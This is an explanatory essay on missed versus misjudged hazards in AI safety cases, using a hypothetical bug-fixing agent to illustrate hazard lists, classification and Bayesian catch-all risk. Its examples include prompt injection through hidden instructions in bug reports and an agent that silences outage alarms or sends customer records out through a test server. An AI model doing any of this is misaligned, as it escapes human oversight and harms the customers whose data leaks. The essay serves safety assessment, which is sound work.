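# Missed Hazards and Misjudged Hazards in AI Safety Cases

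## Safety cases and the hazard lists they rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms write them to get permission to operate, and developers of the most capable AI models have started to adopt the idea. A typical safety case lists the ways a system could cause harm and shows that each is unlikely, mild or prevented. It can go wrong by leaving out a harm or by misjudging one that is listed.

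In engineering, a hazard is a condition or behaviour that could lead to harm, such as fuel leaking close to a hot pipe. A pathway is a specific chain of events that leads from a hazard to harm. For example, the fuel drips onto the pipe and ignites, and the fire spreads through a compartment with no extinguisher. The hazard list is the set of hazards and pathways that the assessors considered when they made their decision. AI researchers more often write "threat model" where a safety engineer would write "hazardous event", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats the two as roughly equivalent.

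### From rulebooks to arguments

Safety regulation began with rules based on past accidents. Investigators worked out what had gone wrong, regulators banned it, and a company showed that its plant was safe by showing that it had followed the rules. Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that such rules do not address new kinds of failure, which matter more as systems become more complex and less like their predecessors.

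Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 every plant needs a licence, and one of the standard licence conditions requires an adequate safety case. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, traces how the idea spread to other industries, mostly in response to disasters. An explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and an environmental disaster at Seveso in Italy followed in 1976. By 1984 British regulations required manufacturers to write a safety report on their dangerous substances and the major accidents these could cause. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after 167 men died in the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. The armed forces adopted them too, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in the same popular graphical notation.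 But the judge Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, complained that the military regime had become "paper safety".

The central requirement of all these regimes, according to Wilkinson, is that operators show they have identified and assessed all the relevant risks and reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. Covering all the risks is hard because, as Rushby observes, a system could potentially go wrong in infinitely many ways, and the people looking for them have limited resources.

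### Claims, evidence and doubts

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for the British regulator's inspectors, explains a safety case in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, for example that a reactor's fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal running and foreseeable faults. Evidence consists of facts, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that shows those facts are enough to support the claim. Writers usually arrange the claims as a tree. The top claim is that the system is safe enough, the sub-claims should together establish the top claim, and every branch ends in evidence.

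The tree also needs assumptions. In Rushby's aircraft example, an engineer argues that a component is safe on the ground, in the air, and in transition between the two. The component's safety follows only if the aircraft has no other mode of operation, and somebody has to establish that.

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim in the case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim, as when the tests went well but engineers ran them on the previous version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a test that the current version fails. Although hazards belong to a system and its surroundings and defeaters to the argument about it, Bloomfield and Rushby want people to search equally hard for both and record what they find.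 "There is a serious hazard that nobody listed" is a possible defeater for almost any safety case, and it is awkward because nobody can answer it by pointing to the hazards on the list.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, grew quickly in 2024. That year the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, set out a research programme on safety case "sketches", outlines of the arguments and evidence that might support the safety of models more advanced than any yet built. AISI noted that two developers had already taken up the idea. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" when it outlined policies for a future, more dangerous class of model. Google DeepMind's framework called, at one level of mitigation, for a safety case validated by a red team, people who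 deliberately search for failures.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, worked out what such a document might contain. In their sample objective, the risk is unacceptable if the system's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. Their sample argument, an "inability argument", is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. They break this down into a set of dangerous capabilities and use model tests ("evaluations" or "evals") to show that the model falls short of each. This set is itself a hazard list in coarser terms, and a model could still do harm through a capability that nobody thought to test.

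A safety case covers one system, whereas a safety framework is a company-wide policy on how a developer will assess and limit the risks from all its frontier models. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case could document that the developer has followed its framework, provided it also explains why following the framework is enough. A risk report, such as those Anthropic publishes, is a developer's assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. It is in part a safety case, since it sets out pathways to catastrophe and argues that the risk from each is low. Readers can therefore check its list of pathways for missed or misjudged hazards, as they would any other hazard list.

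Specialists from the older industries question how well the method has transferred to AI. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at release, whereas an aerospace engineer would build the case from the first design decisions onwards. They add that it is still unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify.

Much of that trouble comes from generality. An autopilot has one job in one kind of aircraft, but users may put a general-purpose model to almost any use, and Buhl and colleagues concede that assessing every risk scenario individually is virtually impossible. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) trace the problem to the fact that hazards arise where a system meets its surroundings, which the developer of a general model often does not know in advance. One traditional answer is to define worst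 cases that bound everything milder, such as the largest credible tsunami for a nuclear plant. They warn that it may be hard to find a set of such cases that covers enough for AI.

### From a list of hazards to a safe system

Nobody can test "the system is safe" directly. The writer of a safety case therefore replaces it with claims that people can examine one hazard at a time. The replacement has two parts:

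- each hazard on the list is acceptable;
- the list is sufficient, meaning that whatever is missing from it adds too little risk to change the decision.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby require evidence for any argument that runs over a list of components or hazards. The evidence must show that the list is complete and that the claim "distributes" over its members, so that showing it for each entry is enough to establish the claim about the whole. Distribution can fail even when the list is complete. A hundred hazards that are each just acceptable may pose too much risk in total. Hazards may also occur together, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation says that safety cases commonly treat external hazards separately when they may be linked, as an earthquake and a tsunami are.

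A safety case needs a separate claim that its hazard list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby call completeness a side condition and say that it needs the kind of support that hazard analysis provides. If that support does not exist yet, they suggest adding a placeholder claim that something is missing, so that nobody forgets the gap. Strict completeness is probably too much to ask of any system that operates in the open world, so "sufficient" is the more useful word. But the sufficiency claim is easy to leave out, and without it a company can truthfully declare that all identified hazards are under control when it has identified only one.

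Suppose a software company wants an AI agent to fix bugs overnight, and its board will accept at most a 2% chance per year of a serious incident. The safety team lists three hazards and estimates how likely each is to cause such an incident.

| Hazard | Chance that it arises in a year | Safeguard | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed | Chance of an incident in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
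| The agent deletes customer data by mistake | 10% | Hourly backups | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| An outsider hides instructions in a bug report, and the agent leaks records | 20% | Filter on outgoing traffic | 1 in 50 | 0.4% |
| The agent writes code with a security hole that attackers could exploit | 50% | Human review of every change | 1 in 100 | 0.5% |

The last column is the product of the two probabilities in each row. Its entries add up to 1.0%, and adding them can only overstate the chance that at least one of the incidents happens. The listed hazards therefore come in at half the board's limit. But the board asked about the agent, not about the table. Write *u* for the chance of a serious incident from anything that is not on the list. Then

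chance of a serious incident ≤ 0.1% + 0.4% + 0.5% + *u* = 1.0% + *u*,

and the argument delivers the 2% that the board wants only if *u* is no more than 1.0%. Nothing in the table bears on that. If the team halved the failure rate of all three safeguards, the listed risk would fall to 0.5% and *u* would stay where it was.

Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to make this exact. To weigh a piece of evidence *e* for a claim *c*, they compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. One measure they recommend, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

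(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

The measure is near zero for weak evidence and approaches 1 for strong evidence. Let *c* be the claim that the list of three is sufficient, and let *e* be a successful trial of the backups. The backups would do just as well in the trial whether or not a fourth hazard existed, so *e* is equally probable whether *c* is true or false, and the measure is zero. The trial is therefore no evidence that the list is sufficient, although it is good evidence about the first row of the table.

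Suppose instead that a second team, which has not seen the list, looks for hazards and finds no new ones. Say the chance of that is 0.9 if the list is sufficient and 0.3 if it is not. The measure is then 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5, which is high enough to be useful. With a hurried or inexpert team, the chances might be 0.9 and 0.8, and the measure drops to about 0.06. Bloomfield and Rushby would mostly use words such as "low" and "high" instead of invented decimals. AISI similarly counts a red team's failure to break a system as evidence only if there are positive reasons to trust the search, such as the team's capability and a real incentive to succeed. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues accordingly includes an externally verified report on how the developer identified risks, separate from the model test results.

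Suppose the company goes ahead, and the true risk later turns out to be about 5.5% a year. One possible explanation is that the agent, when told to clear error messages, sometimes switches off the alarms that warn of an outage. Nobody had thought of this hazard and no safeguard covered it, so it added 4.5 percentage points to the risk. Another possible explanation is that the three hazards were the right ones, but the reviewers miss one security hole in ten, so the third row should have read 5%.

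The story about the alarms is an example of a generation failure, because the hazard that mattered was not on the hazard list when the company made its decision. The story about the reviewers is an example of an evaluation failure, because the hazard was on the list but the assessors misjudged its likelihood, its severity or the strength of the safeguards against it.

Professional reviewers of safety cases encounter both missed and misjudged hazards. In its list of common problems, the Office for Nuclear Regulation puts failure to identify important fault scenarios in the same entry as unrealistically low frequency claims for unlikely events. In a 2024 discussion of AI, Bloomfield and Rushby drew a similar distinction between assurance that addresses the wrong risks and assurance whose techniques are inadequate for the risks it does address.

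The board in the example would have seen the same reassuring 1.0% in both cases, but the two errors need very different fixes. A missing hazard calls for a wider search. The company could consult the people who run its servers, read incident logs from similar agents, or pay a second team to write a hazard list from scratch. A wider search would not have corrected the figure for the reviewers, because a misjudged hazard is already on the list. The company needs better evidence about it, which it could get by planting known security holes in the code and counting how many the reviewers catch. That test would not have revealed the problem with the alarms.

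## Telling a missed hazard from a misjudged one

The two errors were easy to tell apart in the example of the bug-fixing agent because the company had a table with three rows, and the hazard was either in it or not. Most assessments are messier. A team may discuss a hazard without writing it down, cover it with a vague heading, or rule it out with an assumption that nobody remembers making. Two careful people can then read the same documents and disagree about whether the team missed the hazard or misjudged it, often because they have different lists, dates, or levels of detail in mind.

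### Exact definitions

To classify a case, first fix the assessor, who may be a person, a team or a whole company. Then fix the date of the decision and the grain, which is how specifically one describes the hazard. "The model misbehaves" is a coarse description. "The agent switches off the outage alarms when told to clear error messages" is a fine one. With those settled:

- A generation failure has occurred if the assessor had not considered the hazard at that grain by that date, and a correct view of it would have changed the decision.
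- An evaluation failure has occurred if the assessor had considered the hazard at that grain by that date, but misjudged its likelihood, its severity or the strength of its safeguards by enough to change the decision.

"Misjudged" means wrong, which is different from careless. A team can follow the best evidence of its day and still commit an evaluation failure.

The condition about changing the decision excludes bad luck. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide to thinking about risk, notes that specialists can calculate the probability of extreme waves very precisely, and that engineers build offshore platforms to withstand them up to some limit. If a wave beyond that limit wrecks a platform, and the engineers had its probability right, then nobody missed or misjudged the hazard, because the engineers had accepted a small risk and were unlucky.

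Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, use roulette to separate what people never imagined from what they imagined and wrongly ruled out. An American wheel has a pocket marked 00 and a European wheel does not. Suppose Anna and Ben sit down at an American table. Anna has only ever heard of European wheels, so she never thinks of 00. Ben knows both kinds but mistakes this wheel for a European one, so he thinks of 00 and dismisses it. They place the same bets and are equally surprised when 00 comes up. Anna's error is a generation failure, which she could have avoided by learning that such a pocket exists, while Ben's is an evaluation failure, which he could have avoided just by looking at the wheel.

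It matters who the assessor is, because one group may know about a hazard that another does not. The Norwegian guide calls a serious event a "black swan" if it is surprising relative to someone's knowledge and beliefs, and it distinguishes three types: events unknown to everyone, events that others knew about but the assessment left out, and events that the assessors identified but dismissed as too improbable. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) gives the same three. The first two are generation failures, because the assessors had not considered the event. The third is an extreme evaluation failure, and the company's underestimate of the risk from security holes is a milder one.

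Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, argue that the term "black swan" should be kept for events unknown to everyone, and that the wider definition leads to poor risk management. They have a point, because no one can tell from a label that covers both errors which remedy to try. NASA's category of "unknown and underappreciated" risks has the same drawback.

Whether people knew of a hazard also doesn't reliably show whether they had considered it. According to the Norwegian guide, specialists believed until about 1960 that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this belief, but the experimenters had used too little gas. In one sense nobody knew of the danger, but people had thought of it, tested it and ruled it out. A plant designer who relied on their conclusion would therefore have shared the profession's evaluation failure.

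The date of a decision matters for a similar reason. Suppose the company approves its agent in January, and an engineer first thinks of the alarm problem in March. The safety team then adds it to the list with a reassuringly low estimate, and the board renews its approval in June. The January decision contains a generation failure and the June decision contains an evaluation failure, although the hazard is the same. In the roulette example from *Faulkner and colleagues*, 00 also changes category once the player learns which wheel is in use.

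The level of detail at which a hazard is described causes more trouble than either. According to the Norwegian guide, a major accident somewhere in the oil industry over the next ten years would surprise nobody, but one on a particular platform would surprise its crew. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on one installation has a probability of about 1 in 100 across a hundred of them. The guide also notes that a blowout was an obvious hazard to include in any risk analysis, but the combination of events that caused the Deepwater Horizon blowout was unforeseen.

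### Five hard cases

All five cases below take place at the company with the bug-fixing agent. In each, the hazard was serious enough that a correct view of it would have changed the board's mind.

An engineer on the night shift saw the agent mute an alarm during a trial and mentioned it to a colleague. The safety team never heard about it, so their document does not mention it. If the safety team is the assessor, this is a generation failure, even though the whole night shift knew. Because the cause was poor communication rather than a lack of imagination, interviewing the night shift would help the team more than another brainstorm. If the company is the assessor, we need a rule for whose knowledge counts as the company's. A reasonable rule is to count the knowledge of the people responsible for the assessment and for the decision. Under that rule, if the head of safety had known about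 the muted alarm and kept it out of the document, the company would have considered the hazard, and the omission would have been a judgement.

Now suppose the assessment states that it does not cover misuse by the company's own staff, and a disgruntled employee gets the agent to copy out the customer records. This is exclusion by scope, because the team knew of the hazard and deliberately left it out. Leaving it out is sensible only if the risk is small or somebody else is dealing with it, and both are judgements about the hazard. If the judgement the team relied on proves wrong, the error is an evaluation failure, even though it looks like an omission because the hazard has no row in the table.

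A team can support such an exclusion with evidence. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, publishes guidance on uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how often a plant's possible accidents will happen. For items missing from an assessment's scope, it recommends a conservative or "bounding" analysis, which deliberately errs on the side of overstating the risk. The company's listed hazards took up half of the board's 2% limit. If the risk from staff misuse is 0.3% even under pessimistic assumptions, the team can leave it out of the detailed analysis and still have 0.7 percentage points for everything else.

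A hazard counts as excluded by scope only if somebody had it in mind. If the document excluded "everything outside the production servers", and that area contained a hazard nobody had thought of, the team made no judgement about it and the error is a generation failure. An earlier draft of the NRC guidance groups unrecognised phenomena with factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed way to treat, and calls both "completeness uncertainty". They should be separated here, because a team that leaves out a known hazard when it cannot calculate the risk has still chosen to go ahead without it.

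The third case concerns an assumption that nobody noticed making. The safety team tests the agent in an environment that holds a copy of the real customer records, and everyone assumes that this environment has no internet access. But it can reach one outside server to download software updates, and the agent uses that connection to send the records out. This is a generation failure because nobody considered whether the records could leak during tests. The team would have said no if asked, but the definitions depend only on what the assessors actually considered. If somebody had written in the document that records could not leak during tests because "the test environment has no internet access", that would have been a claim about the hazard, and the error would be an evaluation failure.

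Unnoticed assumptions can also distort the estimate for a hazard that is on the list. The Norwegian guide gives the example of a risk analysis for a bus accident that assumes everyone is wearing a seat belt, when only a few passengers are. This is an evaluation failure, however well hidden the assumption was, because the accident is on the list and the analysts have misjudged its severity. The hazard would count as missed if the assumption had kept it off the list.

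In the fourth case, somebody at a workshop asks, "What if it silences the alarms?" The chair says, "It would never do that," and the group moves on without an estimate. This is an evaluation failure, because the chair assessed the hazard, though poorly, and judged it too unlikely to pursue. Suppose instead that the chair says, "Good point, we will come back to it," and they never do. This is a generation failure, because the team raised the hazard but failed to follow it up, so nobody has judged it and the board doesn't consider it when making its decision. Minutes often don't show which of these happened, and then an investigator has to ask the people who were there or leave the case open.

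In the last and hardest case, the team's table has a fourth row, "the agent does something outside its task", with a 0.3% chance of a serious incident in a year and "general monitoring" as the safeguard. Nobody examined what the agent might do or how. The agent then switches off the alarms. The safety team can truthfully say that this was outside the agent's task and that they had listed it.

### Does everything fall under some heading?

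If the safety team's defence works, it works for almost everyone. Any harm an AI agent causes fits under "the agent does something outside its task" or "the agent does its task badly". A still broader row, "something else goes wrong", would cover every hazard. Such a row is a catch-all, the hypothesis that something not on the list happens. A critic can therefore argue that assessors never miss a hazard and only give some heading too low a probability. On this view, every failure is an evaluation failure, and there is no distinction between missed and misjudged hazards.

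People write hazard lists to do something about the hazards, so a listing should count only if it was specific enough to direct a test or a safeguard. The critic is right that a broad enough description will cover anything, but nobody can test for "something else goes wrong". An engineer given only "the agent does something outside its task" might check whether the agent deletes files or sends emails, and would have no particular reason to check the alarms. An engineer given "the agent interferes with monitoring" would probably check them, even though that entry does not mention alarms either.

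A hazard description does not always need fine detail to meet this standard. Suppose the team had responded to the same broad heading by giving the agent an account that could only change source code. That safeguard would protect against alarm-silencing and many other hazards that nobody has thought of, so the broad heading would have been specific enough. If the account turned out to have wider permissions than the team believed, the team would have misjudged a safeguard, which is an evaluation failure. The right level of detail therefore depends on what protection was available. It is the coarsest description from which a competent person could have devised a test or safeguard that would have dealt with the hazard.

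The NRC guidance generally does not treat a model's level of detail as a source of uncertainty, on the grounds that analysts could add detail if necessary. That is fair when analysts know the mechanisms and have grouped them for convenience, but not when nobody has thought of the mechanism, because analysts then don't know what detail to add.

Misjudging a listed hazard is an evaluation failure even if the misjudgment happened because nobody thought of something. Suppose the company overrated its reviewers because nobody had thought of "reviewers skim long changes on a Friday afternoon". The misjudged safeguard then looks like a missed mechanism, and on that reasoning every evaluation failure would become a generation failure. But by the same standard as before, the hazard wasn't missed, because "the agent writes code with a security hole" was already specific enough to suggest a test with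 planted holes, whatever made the reviewers miss the real ones. Possibly nobody thought of that test. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, observes that people can fail to conceive of methods, instruments and experiments as well as theories. A team that lists a hazard but never thinks of the right experiment has failed to imagine a test for a hazard it had already identified.

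Whether an entry is specific enough is still a matter of degree, and hindsight makes it harder to judge. Once people know about the alarms, they can easily persuade themselves that "outside its task" included them. A fairer check is to show the entry to an engineer who does not know what happened and ask what they would test or build in response. If several such engineers disagree, the case is borderline, and an investigator should say so and give the result at both levels of detail.

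### Unconceived and inconceivable

A hazard can be missing from a list either because nobody searched well enough or because nobody at the time could have thought of it. Philosophers of science have argued at length about this difference as it applies to scientific theories.

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford notes that scientists often reason by elimination. They consider rival explanations of some phenomenon, refute all but one, and accept the survivor. This is reliable only if they consider all the plausible explanations. Stanford argues from history that they usually do not, so we should doubt even our best theories about the fundamental nature of things. His main evidence comes from nineteenth-century work on heredity. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) recounts that Darwin thought parents' features directly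 cause the similar features of their offspring, and did not consider that inherited material might be a common cause of both. Stanford found comparable gaps in the work of Francis Galton and August Weismann. He insists that the missing theories were serious candidates even by the standards of the time.

Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, reply that this is true of only some missing theories. They distinguish theories that scientists had conceived, theories that they could have conceived but did not, and theories that were inconceivable given what anyone then knew. Einstein's special relativity, published in 1905, was inconceivable in Newton's day. It needed the idea that many frames of reference are equally good, which physicists worked out in the 1880s with nineteenth-century mathematics. It also needed Fizeau's measurements of the speed of light in moving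 water and a way of thinking about concepts that Einstein took partly from Hume and Mach. All of this was available by about 1900, so for a few years scientists could have conceived the theory but had not. Buonocore and colleagues accept that Stanford's argument applies to periods like that one, but they deny that Newton failed at anything.

Stanford had already answered a milder version of this criticism, that Newton's contemporaries would have found relativity implausible. He argued that standards of plausibility keep changing, so we should not trust our own. Buonocore and colleagues respond that his argument works only for ideas that somebody was in a position to form and then dismiss.

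A hazard missing from the list leaves the system equally unsafe whether or not anyone could have conceived of it, so both cases are generation failures. The difference affects the remedy. A better search can find a conceivable hazard, but against an inconceivable one an organisation can only leave a wide safety margin, limit the damage that any failure could do, and watch for early signs. The difference also affects blame, so "nobody could have thought of it" is a convenient claim after an accident. Buonocore and colleagues admit that one can identify the conceivable cases only in retrospect. The best evidence is probably whether somebody else with the same information at the same date thought of the hazard.

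Stanford's argument does not cover ideas that people had and rejected. *Should a historically motivated anti-realist be a Stanfordite?* (2019) points out that the successors of some discarded theories were already on record, so Stanford cannot use those cases as evidence. Aristarchus of Samos, for example, proposed a sun-centred system in antiquity. Such cases resemble the workshop where the chair said, "It would never do that." Ruhmkorff suggests that they are relatively rare in science. On a hypothesis he calls "the devil you don't know", an accepted theory is much more likely to be replaced by one that nobody had conceived than by one that scientists had considered and rejected. If so, scientists are better at comparing theories than at generating them. However, three biologists working on the same problem within about 25 years are weak evidence for that conclusion, and it might not apply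 to safety engineers.

Ruhmkorff also warns against inferring too much from a missed alternative. If people are bad at spotting tigers, it doesn't follow that tigers are probably always around. Similarly, a team that has missed one hazard has learned that its search was weak, but not how many hazards are left. He also takes seriously the objection that a scientific community may think of alternatives that its individual members overlook, which is another reason to say who the assessor is.

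The grain problem also arises in this debate. Muntean (2025) asks how a theory differs from its unconceived alternatives, and without an answer nobody can say whether a new theory was truly absent before. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, suggests looking at a finer grain than whole theories. Thomson, Rutherford and Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but all believed in negative charge, and experimenters could manipulate charged things in highly systematic ways. He thinks this sort of detailed causal knowledge tends to survive when theories change. His standard resembles the one for hazards, since both depend on whether a description was good enough to act on.

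### A procedure for classifying cases

A reviewer first records the assessor, the date of the decision and the hazard that mattered. The reviewer describes the hazard in the most general terms that would still have let a competent person devise a test or safeguard that would have dealt with it. The reviewer then answers the following questions in order, once for each hazard.

1. Would a correct view of this hazard have changed the decision? If no, there was no failure of either kind. If yes, go to question 2.
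2. Had the assessor considered the hazard by that date, either by name or under a broader heading? Deliberate exclusions and spoken dismissals count as considering it. If yes, go to question 3. If no, go to question 4.
3. Was what the assessor considered specific enough to direct a test or a safeguard against this hazard? If yes, it is an evaluation failure. If no, go to question 4.
4. Could the assessor have reached the right decision by correcting a judgement about something already on the list, without first thinking of this hazard? If yes, the result is mixed. If no, it is a generation failure.

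Question 4 includes the words "without first thinking of this hazard" because leaving out a hazard that falls under a listed heading always makes the estimate for that heading too low. If that were enough for a mixed result, every vague heading would produce one. The result is mixed only if the assessor had some independent way to find the mistake.

One example is the company whose table had the row "the agent does something outside its task", rated at 0.3% a year. With the other three rows, the listed risk came to 1.3%, and the board approved the agent. The assessor is the safety team, the date is the day of the approval, and the hazard is that the agent interferes with monitoring. This hazard alone posed more risk than the board would accept, so the answer to question 1 is yes. The row's broad heading covered the hazard, so the answer to question 2 is also yes. For question 3, three engineers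 who have not heard about the incident read the heading and propose tests for deleted files, unwanted emails and unauthorised purchases. None of them mentions alarms or monitoring, so the answer is no.

That leaves question 4. Suppose the firm that sells the agent keeps a register of incidents, and it lists three serious ones a year among fifty similar customers, all filed as "unexpected action" with no cause given. That is a rate of 6% per customer per year. The safety team could have looked this up, seen that 0.3% was far too low, and advised the board to refuse, without knowing what the agent was doing. The answer to question 4 is therefore yes, and the case is mixed. Without the register or other independent evidence about the heading, the answer would be no and the case would be a generation failure.

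## The probability of hazards nobody listed

The safety team at the company with the bug-fixing agent added up its three listed hazards and got 1.0% a year, but it had no figure for *u*, the chance of a serious incident from anything else. A longer list has the same gap. If *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the yearly risks from *n* listed hazards, then

total risk ≤ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ + *u*.

The last term is the risk from the catch-all. Assessors who leave it out have in effect set it to zero, which few of them would defend. Deciding what to write instead is harder. They could work *u* out from evidence, ask people for their best guess, or look up how far wrong similar assessments have been. Looking up past errors is probably the best option, although it has its own problems.

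### Why the catch-all has no likelihood

Bayes' rule is the standard way to learn from evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a probability. When evidence arrives, one multiplies each probability by the hypothesis's likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose one of the company's servers goes down and the logs show a burst of odd traffic. Before looking at the traffic, the team gave 60% to hidden instructions in a bug report, 30% to an attacker using a security hole, and 10% to the catch-all for causes not on the list. Odd traffic has a probability of 0.2 if the cause was hidden instructions and 0.1 if it was a security hole. Multiplying these by the team's initial probabilities gives 0.12 and 0.03. The team also needs the probability of odd traffic given an unlisted cause. Some unlisted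 causes would make odd traffic almost certain and others would make it almost impossible, and the team has no way to average over causes it cannot name. The catch-all ends up below 1% if the team picks 0.01 and at 37.5% if it picks 0.9.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in an essay on Thomas Kuhn and Bayesian reasoning, thought this likelihood intractable, because working it out would mean foreseeing the future of science. He preferred to compare only theories that somebody has stated. In the server example, this comparison favors hidden instructions over the security hole by 0.12 to 0.03, or 4 to 1, whatever the team assumes about the catch-all. That is enough for a scientist choosing between two theories. But the company's board needs to know whether the total risk is below 2%, and it can't work that out from the ratio between any two rows of the table.

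Abner Shimony, another philosopher of science, had suggested reserving some probability for the catch-all and giving each new theory a share of that reserve. John Earman objected that the reserve runs down. If it starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the fifth theory starts at about 0.3%, however good it is. Shrinking the reserve also seems backwards for hazards, because a team that has just had four surprises has some reason to expect a fifth and should perhaps be increasing its reserve.

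More recently, *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) proposed representing the catch-all by a set of probability assignments instead of a single number. For the server, the team would then report the whole range, from under 1% to 37.5%. This is honest, but a range that wide often won't settle the decision.

Extra assumptions can narrow the range of plausible probabilities for unlisted hazards. "Something else goes wrong" is too vague to have a likelihood, but "something else goes wrong at a steady rate of 1% per company per year" has one. If the agent has run for a year at fifty similar companies without a serious incident, the chance of that record is about 60% at a rate of 1%, and only about 5% at a rate of 6%. The record is therefore decent evidence against a high rate. To rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, the company would need about 300 company-years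 without a serious incident. It would also have to assume that future conditions will resemble past ones, which fails if the hazard appears only when the vendor installs a more capable model. Statisticians can also estimate unseen failures from how often a search finds new ones, but this too requires assumptions about how the unseen failures resemble the rest.

### When a new hazard joins the list

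Bayes' rule does not specify what probability to give a hazard when somebody first thinks of it. The rule moves probability among hypotheses that already have some, and nobody had assigned a separate probability to the possibility that the agent might silence the alarms.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) propose a rule that when people discover new possibilities, the old ones keep their probabilities relative to each other. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence eliminates some possibilities and the probabilities of the rest grow in proportion. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because the old probabilities shrink in proportion when new possibilities are added. Karni and Vierø derive it from assumptions about how people choose. The new assumption is that a person's ranking of lotteries does not depend on which courses of action are under consideration.

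Suppose the company asks which hazard would be the cause if a serious incident occurred. If the listed incidents are mutually exclusive, the original table implies 10% for deleted data, 40% for leaked records and 50% for security holes. Then somebody thinks of the alarms, and the team gives that hazard 20%. Under reverse Bayesianism, the original three fall to 8%, 32% and 40%, keeping their ratio at 1:4:5.

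Somebody has to choose the 20%, because the rule only determines how the other figures change afterwards. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's version, which also preserves the old ratios, the old catch-all splits into the new hypothesis and a new catch-all, and the team must still decide how much probability goes to each.

A hazard's share of the blame is also easy to confuse with its risk. Shares must add up to 100%, so a new hazard makes the old ones look smaller, but yearly risks don't have this constraint. If the alarm hazard poses a risk of 4.5% a year, the total rises from 1.0% to about 5.5%, and the other three hazards are practically as dangerous as before. Nearly all the extra probability comes from a lower chance of having no incident that year.

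The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, your partner says she is working late, but you see her going into your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party for you. You had never considered this, and it should lower your confidence that they are having an affair relative to your confidence that they are just good friends.

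The same thing can happen in an investigation. Suppose customer records vanish overnight and no alarm sounds. The team considers two explanations, a mistaken deletion by the agent and an attack by an outsider, and at first thinks them equally likely. But the probability of silence is 0.8 if an attacker did it and only 0.1 if the agent made a mistake, so the odds favour an attacker by 8 to 1. Then an engineer points out that the agent might have switched off the alarms earlier that evening, and the team gives this a probability of one half. The probability of silence is now 0.9 with an attacker and 0.55 with a mistake, so considering a new hazard has reduced the odds between the two old ones to about 1.6 to 1.

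A defender of reverse Bayesianism can reply that the team's starting odds stayed at 1 to 1 and only its reading of the evidence changed. That reply works in this example because it is clear which judgements came before the evidence. In a real assessment, people have usually been mixing prior judgements and evidence for years. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the original rule in a different respect, so that a discovery can also rule out possibilities that people had taken seriously. A team that finds a new hazard should therefore review the rest of its table as well as add a row.

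Karni and Vierø (2016) also consider people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine. They show how, under their assumptions, a person's choices can reveal how likely that person thinks such a discovery is. For example, if the board pays extra for insurance that covers any cause of loss, that may show how much it worries about unknown causes, but not whether it worries too much or too little.

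### The chance that the argument is wrong

A different approach is to ask how reliable the whole calculation is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of a catastrophe *given that the argument behind the calculation is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either while the argument is sound or while it is flawed, and these cases do not overlap, so

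P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the second multiplied by the probability of the first given the second. Applying this to both terms gives

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report usually gives only P(*X* | *A*). Suppose this is one in a million and the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a million. The second is one in a thousand times P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

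| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Contribution of the sound case | Contribution of the flawed case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 in a million | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 10 in a million | about 11 in a million |
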